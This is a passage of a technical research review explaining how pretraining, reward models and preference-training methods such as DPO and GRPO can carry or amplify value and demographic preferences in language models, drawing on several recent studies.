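The formula works for any two models, even if neither came from the other. The log ratio can be very large for tokens that neither model would ever produce, so the team multiplied it by the token's average probability under the two models.

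In the reward that would turn Gemma 2 2B into Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" scored highest and "Love" lowest, apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 combinations of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, and the gap generally grew with model size. These 21 comparisons used tuned models, so the base-model evidence covers only one fairly small model from each family.

### How much preference data it takes

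Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings. With one dataset of about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training, and then stayed roughly constant.

Training on the same preference data moved the two models' scores closer together. The Gemma-based model's scores rose for agency words such as "choice" and fell for communion words such as "neighbors". The Llama-based model's scores rose for "families" and "marriages" and fell for "accuracy".

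The team also trained on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs from a second dataset. More data narrowed the gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based models, but it took roughly 100,000 pairs to largely close it. The choice of dataset made little difference. A third reward model, built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B, favored communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one, and training on over 100,000 pairs didn't close its gap with the Llama-based model.

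Another developer's Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models still differed greatly after training on more than 630,000 preference pairs, so we can't treat 100,000 pairs as a general threshold. That developer used a method designed to preserve the language model's ability to write text, which may also have preserved its values.

These experiments started from the tuned versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen, so the reward models could have inherited values from the companies' earlier post-training as well as from pretraining. The token probabilities of the base versions suggest that pretraining is the more likely source for Llama and Gemma, but testing this directly would require training reward models on the base versions. The team also used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Training all the weights might remove more of the inherited difference.

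### How an inherited value could reach a chat model

The RLHF formula shows how pretraining can affect a chat model by two routes. For a choice between candidates A and B, it becomes

log-odds of B after tuning = log-odds of B before tuning + β × [r(B) − r(A)]

The first term on the right comes from the chat model's starting point, and the second comes from the reward model. The reward model's scores reflect both what it learned from preference data and what it inherited from its base model.

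Suppose a chat model chooses B half the time before RLHF, so its log-odds of choosing B are zero. Training the reward model on the preference data makes it score B higher, which adds 0.5 to the chat model's log-odds, and an association from the reward model's pretraining adds another 0.5. The tuned chat model then chooses B 73% of the time, compared with 62% without that association. Someone comparing the chat model before and after tuning would attribute the whole rise from 50% to 73% to post-training, although half of the shift in log-odds came from the reward model's pretraining.

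This can happen even when the chat model's base model really is at parity, because the developer may have built the reward model on a different base model. If the chat model and the reward model share a base model, that base model could still contain the association without showing it in its choices on a particular test. Predicting the next word of a hiring prompt and scoring a finished answer are different tasks, so they may draw on different associations.

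Inheritance through the reward model probably matters most where preference data are sparse. Raters compare many answers about cooking or computer code, but they probably seldom compare an answer that hires a Black applicant with one that hires an equally qualified white applicant. A hundred thousand general pairs might contain only a few that bear directly on such a choice, so the reward model has to generalize from other comparisons.

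None of this rules out overcorrection. Raters who reward sensitivity towards minorities could push the scores past parity on any base model, though bias inherited from the base model could favour the majority and weaken the effect. To separate the two influences, researchers could train reward models on several base models with the same preference data, then have them score pairs of hiring decisions that differ only in whom they favour. Differences between the reward models would have to come from their base models. If they all favoured the same group by about the same amount, the preference data would be the more likely source, unless the base models all favoured that group before reward-model training.

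DPO has no separate reward model, so it removes the second route in its usual form. But the chat model still generalises from preference pairs using what it already knows, so its pretraining can affect what it learns from them.

### Honesty and kindness across eight training runs

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, trained every combination of two starting models, two preference datasets and two training methods, for a total of eight runs. The starting models were the tuned Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. One dataset, UltraFeedback, uses synthetic judgements and emphasises following instructions and telling the truth. The other, Anthropic's HH-RLHF, uses human judgements and emphasises helpfulness and harmlessness. The training methods were DPO and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning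 algorithm for RLHF.

The test measured how a model balances honesty and kindness. In one scenario, somebody asks an expert baker how their cake tasted, and the prompt gives the baker's true opinion as one to five stars. The model chooses what the baker would say from eight phrases, such as "not amazing". Murthy and colleagues then fitted a formula that psychologists had developed for polite speech in people:

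total value of a phrase = w₁ × information + w₂ × kindness + w₃ × impression made

The weights show how much the speaker cares about conveying the truth, making the listener feel good, and appearing to have a particular balance of the two. Another number, φ, describes that balance, from 0 if the speaker wants to seem purely kind to 1 if they want to seem purely informative. φ was 0.49 for people asked to be informative and 0.37 for people asked to be kind.

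The largest shifts came in the first quarter of preference training. Whatever the dataset and method, the Qwen models put more weight on information than the Llama models, and less on the impression they made. As expected, UltraFeedback increased the weight on information in both models, and HH-RLHF increased the weight on kindness. But training on the same dataset did not make the two models alike, and Murthy and colleagues conclude that the starting model may have mattered more than the data or the method.

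They base this conclusion on the curves for the eight runs and give no standardised effect size for the comparison. Their figures for φ don't fully support it. With DPO, φ rose almost to 1 in both Qwen runs, while Llama remained more balanced. With PPO, all four runs ended near 0.7, so the difference between the starting models largely disappeared on this measure. Qwen's φ was nearly 0.3 lower with PPO than with DPO, which is substantial given that a low level of reasoning raised φ by only 0.23 in commercial models.

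The convergence may have come from the reward model. Every PPO run used ArmoRM, which is built on Llama 3 8B and is one of the ten reward models that Christian and colleagues examined. Some of Llama's values could have reached Qwen through ArmoRM's scores. Murthy and colleagues didn't test this, and the preference data used to train ArmoRM could also explain the result. Repeating the PPO runs with a Qwen-based reward model trained on the same data would help distinguish these explanations.

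The starting models had already gone through their companies' post-training, so a lasting difference between Qwen and Llama doesn't necessarily come from pretraining. Murthy and colleagues also used supervised fine-tuning to train all the models on the preferred answers before preference training, which may have made them more alike. The study covered only two model families, so it can't show how much starting models differ in general.

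The results are also relevant to whether tuned models simply prefer kinder answers. *Using Cognitive Models to Reveal Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy and Qian, 2025), a summary of the study, reports that by default, models often put being informative ahead of being kind. A model could still favour the needier of two applicants, because that choice doesn't require it to say anything false.

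### Reward models on group names and dialect

Neither of these studies measured how models value demographic groups. A preference for "freedom" over "love" has no obvious connection to whether a model would hire a woman or a man. Other reward-model studies come closer to measuring this, and they show that inherited values are only part of the explanation.

Christian and colleagues (2025) found very low scores for some words that refer to minorities. One Gemma-based reward model scored "blacks" at −9.25 as an answer to the question about the greatest thing ever, close to "killers" at −9.31. A Llama-based model from the same developer gave "homosexuals" the second-lowest score in its vocabulary. They suggest that post-training is the cause, because minorities appear disproportionately in the unsafe or rejected answers in preference data. The reward model could then learn to penalise the words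 themselves.

This would be a side effect of safety training, but the opposite of overcorrection. However, "blacks" and "homosexuals" are also terms many people find offensive, and a base model could have learned their hostile associations from web text. A low score for "blacks" doesn't show unequal treatment unless a matching word such as "whites" scores higher. A chat model trained on these scores might also learn to avoid mentioning a group without learning to choose against its members.

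The same study found that most of the reward models gave higher scores to more common words, which suggests another influence from pretraining. If this bias extended to decisions about people, it should favor groups that web text mentions often, such as Americans.

Reward models often prefer standard English to African American English, and *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that they also steer conversations towards standard English when the user writes in African American English. But *The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) found that the preferred dialect depends on the task. Ten reward models scored reasoning problems written in each dialect, with the same correct answer after both versions. On average, they scored the standard version higher for algorithm problems and the African American English version higher for logic and planning. All the differences were small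 (d ≤ 0.25).

Elle also tested nine base models, and all of them predicted African American English less well than standard English, giving its tokens about 57% as much probability on average. Reward models don't penalise the dialect on every task, although they should if they simply inherited their base models' token probabilities. The link that Christian and colleagues found for agency and communion may therefore not hold for other preferences.

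Reward models can also score words differently in isolation than in context. Elle found that words appearing only in dialect texts scored higher in isolation than words appearing only in standard texts, even though the reward models sometimes penalised whole problems written in the dialect. This is a reason to be cautious about every result based on one-word answers, including "freedom" and "love".

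In one of Elle's comparisons, a reward model that the Allen Institute for AI built on the base version of Llama 8B scored standard English 0.41 points higher than African American English on average, while its counterpart built on an instruction-tuned version scored African American English 0.19 points higher. Instruction tuning therefore probably reversed the preference. This is only one pair of reward models, and Elle trained none of her own, so she can't identify which training examples caused the reversal.

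## Same base model with different preference data

Reward models built on different base models can keep different values after training on the same preference data. The reverse experiment keeps the base model fixed and changes the post-training data, to measure how much of a preference post-training can create on its own. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran this experiment in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, with survey questions on which two groups of Americans disagree. When one group's answers made up a modest majority of the training examples, the trained model usually agreed with that group by a larger majority.

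### Survey answers in eleven mixtures

Liu and colleagues compared Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people who have at most a high school education, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. For each pair, they used only Pew Research Center survey questions on which the two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale's midpoint. For example, one group's answer might be "very harmful" and the other's "somewhat helpful".

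They trained on half the questions, each reworded 25 times, and kept the other half for testing. Each training example gave one of two groups' answers. Eleven mixtures varied the first group's share of the examples from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. They trained the base models Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B using each of five training sequences: SFT alone, SFT then DPO, SFT then GRPO, SFT then DPO then GRPO, and SFT then GRPO then DPO. The last stage used the mixture under test, and any earlier stages used an even mixture.

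The agreement score is

agreement = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions on which the model gives group 1's and group 2's most common answer. A score of 0.5 means equal agreement. The amplification score is how much further the agreement score lies from 0.5 than the training share does, on the same side. Suppose 70% of the training examples give the Democratic answer. On 100 questions, the trained model gives the Democratic answer 85 times, the Republican answer 13 times and some other answer twice. Its agreement score is 85/98, or 0.87, and its amplification is 0.17, or 17 points.

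The table shows the published scores averaged over the three models and three pairs of groups. A model that agreed equally with both groups regardless of the mixture would score −25, and one that always agreed with the more common group would score +25.

| Training sequence | Amplification on questions covered in training | Amplification on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | +15.4 | −5.0 |
| SFT, DPO | +16.5 | −6.6 |
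| SFT, GRPO | +8.9 | −7.7 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | +4.4 | −10.3 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | +12.9 | −8.8 |

The training sequences amplified the imbalance on the covered questions in 44 of the 45 combinations of model, groups and sequence. The exception was Qwen3 on education after SFT, GRPO and DPO, which scored −5.7. The two sequences that ended in GRPO amplified the imbalance least.

The models still had a preference on new questions, despite the negative scores in the last column. The mixtures were on average 25 points from an even split, and agreement moved 15 to 20 points towards the more common group. A tilt in the answers to some questions can evidently affect answers to others. This matters for hiring and life-saving choices, because post-training data probably contain few examples of either.

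Some of the amplification comes from the scoring. Liu and colleagues counted only the model's most likely answer. If SFT taught a model to give the Democratic answer a probability of 60%, exactly as in its training data, that answer would rank first every time and the agreement score would be 1. They therefore repeated the analysis with the models' full probabilities. Amplification fell for all five sequences, most for SFT, but it didn't disappear.

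Even that check can't fully separate what the model learned from the effects of the scoring method, because it compares the model with the groups' actual answers, which are often similar. Suppose 55% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans choose the first of two options. A model that gives this option a probability of 60%, slightly above the Democrats' share, would again get an agreement score of 1 without having amplified anything.

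Liu and colleagues found that the effect shrank when they trained and tested the models with a written chain of thought before each answer. The models still learned which group to agree with, but their agreement roughly matched the training share instead of exaggerating it.

The experiment can't show what the base models contributed. Before training, they chose the first option on at least 94.9% of the questions regardless of its content, so Liu and colleagues didn't score their opinions. After SFT on an even mixture, agreement on new questions ranged from 0.36 to 0.64. This variation could reflect inherited opinions, but with only 52 to 100 questions in each test, chance could explain much of it.

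A model could also agree with a group's opinions without valuing its members more. It could answer every question as a Democrat would and still treat Democratic and Republican job applicants alike. Liu and colleagues ran their trained models on three tests of social bias, including the scenarios that Anthropic had used for Claude 2, and the results didn't consistently match the opinions the models had learned.

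### Why DPO enlarges a tilt

The DPO loss itself explains why a small majority in the data can become a large one in the model. Suppose the training pairs set answer A against answer B many times, and the labels prefer A in a share p of them. The loss is lowest when

change in the model's log-odds of A over B = log[p / (1 − p)] / k

where k sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. (DPO papers write β for k, but it is the inverse of the β in the RLHF formula above.) Liu and colleagues set k to 0.1. If 60% of the labels prefer A, the log-odds in the labels are 0.41, so the model's log-odds of choosing A should rise by 4.1. A model that started at 50% would end at 98%. In practice, training usually stops before it reaches this point.

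SFT doesn't multiply the tilt this way, because its loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 60%. GRPO might seem worse than DPO, because a model would get the most reward in this experiment by always answering A, which was rewarded 60% of the time, compared with 40% for B.

GRPO amplified less, probably because it often had little to learn from. If the eight answers it samples for a prompt are all the same, none scores above the average. DPO makes models very confident in their answers, even when they are trained on a balanced mixture. Liu and colleagues suggest that this may be why GRPO had little effect after DPO. If they are right, the low amplification in that sequence reflects weak learning and doesn't show that GRPO is a fairer method.

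### Removing a preference the model already has

If the labels are evenly split, the log-odds in the formula are zero, so DPO should leave the model's preference unchanged. Liu and colleagues found almost no change. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with SFT on each of the eleven party mixtures, producing models whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99, and then trained each model further on every mixture.

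A second round of SFT brought all eleven models to equal agreement (0.5) when the new mixture was between 40% and 60% Democratic. DPO on an even mixture left the models close to their original preference. DPO brought an extreme model back to 0.5 only when the opposing group had a clear majority in the data.

The team repeated the test on the other two base models. The table shows how many of the eleven starting models couldn't reach equal agreement under any new mixture.

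| Training on the old mixture | Training on the new mixture | Llama 3.1 | Qwen3 | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | SFT | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SFT | DPO or GRPO | at most 2 | at most 2 | at most 2 |
| SFT, DPO | GRPO | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| SFT, GRPO | DPO | 3 | 7 | 0 |

The models in the last two rows had two rounds of training on the old mixture instead of one, which may partly explain why their preferences lasted.

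A developer could therefore run DPO on perfectly balanced data and still release a model with an inherited skew, so a skew in the model doesn't show that the preference data were tilted. SFT on balanced examples is more likely to remove the skew, at least if the examples cover the decision in question. However, the preferences in this experiment came from a few thousand SFT examples. Preferences learned from trillions of tokens in pretraining might be harder to remove, or easier if they are weaker.

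An earlier preference can also affect a model after later training has reversed it. Liu and colleagues took models trained in two stages and halved the change that the last stage had made to their weights. In models that had learned Republican answers first and then Democratic ones, this flipped 59% of the Democratic answers back to Republican ones. When both stages had favoured the same party, it flipped almost none.

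This result is partly built into the test, because halving the change made by the last stage moves any model back towards its state before that stage. But the same procedure could be useful for comparing a base model with its tuned version. If the tuned model favours Black applicants and the base model penalises them, researchers could scale down the post-training change step by step and see at what point the penalty returns.

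Preferences can also spread through data unrelated to opinions. Liu and colleagues used trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to answer 5,000 questions from a test of school mathematics, general knowledge or common sense, then fine-tuned smaller models on those answers. The smaller models moved towards the opinions of the model that wrote their training data. This happened with all three tests and with small models from the Llama, Qwen3 and OLMo 2 families.

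Many developers train on text from other chatbots, so a model could pick up a skew even from mathematics solutions that another chatbot wrote. If OLMo 3 were retrained without its safety examples and still showed the skew, the skew could still have come from post-training, through other examples that don't mention any group.

### Names at the end of an answer

Survey opinions are only loosely connected to how a model treats people. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) came closer to studying that treatment in *BA-DPO*, where they planted a preference for certain names. They added a signature such as "Emily Miller" to the end of most of the answers in 7,177 pairs from UltraFeedback. The first names came from lists that earlier researchers had used to signal whether someone is a woman or a man, and white or Black.

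Sixty simulated raters then chose between the answers, partly by quality and partly by name. When two answers were identical except for the signature, the woman-coded name won about 72% of the votes if the names differed only in gender, and the Black-coded name won about 67% if they differed only in race. The race figure was lower because a third of the raters leaned against Black-coded names.

The team first trained each model to sign its answers with every kind of name about equally often. They then ran DPO on the raters' votes and, separately, BA-DPO, their version of DPO with a correction for bias. The table shows the probability a model gives each kind of name when asked to sign its answer with a name of its choice.

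| Model | Woman-coded name | Black-coded name |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, before | 49.8% | 51.7% |
| After DPO | 96.4% | 99.1% |
| After BA-DPO | 54.9% | 60.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 46.5% | 52.1% |
| After DPO | 96.7% | 98.6% |
| After BA-DPO | 49.2% | 55.5% |

DPO uses a rater's choice between answers but not the reason for it, so training treated the name as a sign of quality. With k at 0.1, the formula predicts that the log-odds will eventually rise by about 9.5 for woman-coded names and 7.0 for Black-coded ones. In the smaller model, they rose by roughly 3.3 and 4.6. Training therefore stopped well short of its limit, and the log-odds rose more for Black-coded names even though the labels favored them less strongly.

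A model's written output can be more skewed than its probabilities. Before any preference training, the smaller model gave Black-coded names 52% of the probability. But when it wrote signatures at a temperature of 0.7, with the least likely tokens excluded, 79% of them had Black-coded names. These settings concentrate the output on the few most likely names, which happened to be mostly Black-coded, so this kind of sharpening can occur without biased raters.

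### An offset for the raters' bias

The DPO loss for one pair is −log sigmoid(u), where u is k times the change in the model's log-odds of the winning answer over the losing one. BA-DPO adds an offset b:

loss = −log sigmoid(u + b)

The offset is θ if only the winning answer has the attribute, such as a woman-coded name, −θ if only the losing answer has it, and zero otherwise. Training fits θ together with the model. When raters often choose the answer with a woman-coded name regardless of quality, θ can account for those votes, so the model doesn't have to change to fit them. The correction removed 81% to 95% of the shift DPO had caused, with no loss of quality as measured by a separate reward model.

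Ferrara and colleagues also proved a limit on any method of this kind. If we add some amount to the reward for having the attribute and subtract the same amount from every rater's θ, the predicted votes don't change. We can therefore tell from the votes how the raters' biases differ, but not how biased they are overall. If every rater prefers answers with woman-coded names, we can't tell from the votes whether the raters share a bias or those answers really are better.

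The votes can't settle how common the attribute should be. By default, BA-DPO keeps it about as common as it was in the starting model, which removes a skew that comes from the raters but leaves one inherited from the starting model. Developers can instead choose a target frequency.

To test this, the team took the smaller model after ordinary DPO and had it answer new prompts. They made pairs of its answers that differed only in the name, and trained it on every pair in both orders with a fixed offset. Their first attempt only lowered the two rates to 74% and 75%. After they adjusted the offset, the rates averaged 50% for woman-coded names and 47% for Black-coded names, close to parity. Other offsets brought both rates close to 30% or 70%, so the result depends on the chosen target.

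The correction also works only for attributes the developer specifies. When the team corrected for gender but not race, the smaller model's rate for Black-coded names was still 98.6%, and its rate for woman-coded names fell only to 83.6%.

### How small a tilt could be

The name experiment shows that a preference expressed in about 70% of the labels can become nearly certain in the model's choices. But Ferrara and colleagues created that majority themselves, and they know of no public preference data that identify individual raters and contain names coded by gender or race. Choosing a name for a signature also isn't a decision about a person. The team wrote 100 prompts that ask a model to recommend one of two equally qualified candidates, but did not include them in their published tables.

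Their tests with real raters show that training doesn't always amplify a tilt in the preference data. In a public dataset with 227 raters, when one answer was at least 50% longer than the other, raters preferred the longer one 73% of the time. DPO lengthened the smaller model's average answer from 289 to 385 tokens. The raters also preferred answers with formatting, such as headings and bullet points, by almost the same margin, but DPO raised the share of formatted answers only from 58% to 62%, which is within the variation between training runs. This may be partly because fewer than half as many pairs differed in formatting as in length.

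A bias in the preference labels large enough to matter for hiring would still be very hard to rule out. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, post-training raised women's advantage by about 0.10 in log-odds. With k at 0.1, the DPO formula would produce this change if the woman was preferred in only 50.25% of otherwise equal pairs. Nobody would notice so small a bias by reading the data, and a statistical test would need more than 300,000 such pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

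This calculation favors the overcorrection explanation by assuming that DPO runs to its limit and that the data contain many direct choices between men and women, which real preference data probably don't. No experiment here shows that a commercial developer's data have even this small a tilt. Counting how often answers in the OLMo 3 safety data defend a group wouldn't establish such a tilt either, because the count doesn't show which of two people the preferred answer favors when the answers are otherwise equal.

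### Gender training and other attributes

Training a model on one attribute can change how it treats another. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) used DPO to reduce gender bias in the tuned versions of Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They then tested the models on nine attributes using BBQ, a benchmark in which each question describes two people and asks, for example, which one is a bad teacher. Half the questions give the answer in the text, and the rest don't contain enough information, so the right answer to those is "unknown" or similar.

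Overall accuracy rose for every attribute in all three models. But on the questions without enough information to answer, accuracy fell significantly for physical appearance in all three models, and for sexual orientation and disability in Llama 3.1 8B. On those questions, the models named one of the two people without evidence more often than before.

Paraschou and colleagues measured only whether the answers were correct. A model that wrongly names one of two people could be following a stereotype or reversing it, so the lower scores don't show which group was disadvantaged. The study also had no control group of models trained on questions unrelated to gender. Half the training questions taught the models to name a person when the text supported it, and the models may have learned to name someone too readily. Some of Mistral's improvement came from learning to answer in the required format,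 not from a change in bias.

Still, the result makes it more plausible that post-training creates unintended skews. In *Monocultural Biases*, tuning shifted most models against older applicants, and that shift could be a side effect of training on other groups.

### Who gives the feedback

The choice of raters could skew preference data. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate an unfiltered model's answers to prompts about gender. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27.9% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did.

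The team then used DPO to train separate models on equal numbers of ratings from each group, starting from seven different models. GPT-4o mini scored the results. The average differences were:

| Models compared | Trait | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on women's ratings, minus men's | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Trained on liberals' ratings, minus conservatives' | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| Trained on white people's ratings, minus Black people's | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |

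All three differences are statistically significant but small. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242 compared with no training, about seven times the difference between using women's and men's ratings. Unlike the effects of the gender training on BBQ, these differences didn't carry over to other traits. For example, models trained on women's toxicity ratings were no more or less emotionally aware than those trained on men's.

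How Ali and colleagues combined the ratings mattered more than whose ratings they used. Toxicity fell by 0.242 when they kept every rating, by 0.229 when they averaged the ratings of each answer, and by only 0.158 when they used the majority rating. Since averaging worked almost as well as keeping every rating, having more training examples doesn't explain most of the difference between keeping every rating and using the majority.

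Majority voting can also strengthen a preference in the data before training begins. If each of three raters independently has a 60% chance of preferring answer A, the majority will prefer it about 65% of the time. In the DPO formula, this makes the resulting change in the model's log-odds 50% larger.

Ali and colleagues measured the tone of a model's answers rather than how it chooses between people, so their small effects don't rule out a larger effect of the raters on hiring decisions. Written guidelines that tell every rater to mark down slights against minorities could also bias the labels, even if the raters perfectly represented the public, because a bias they all share doesn't cancel out the way opposing biases partly did for race in Ferrara and colleagues' simulated votes.
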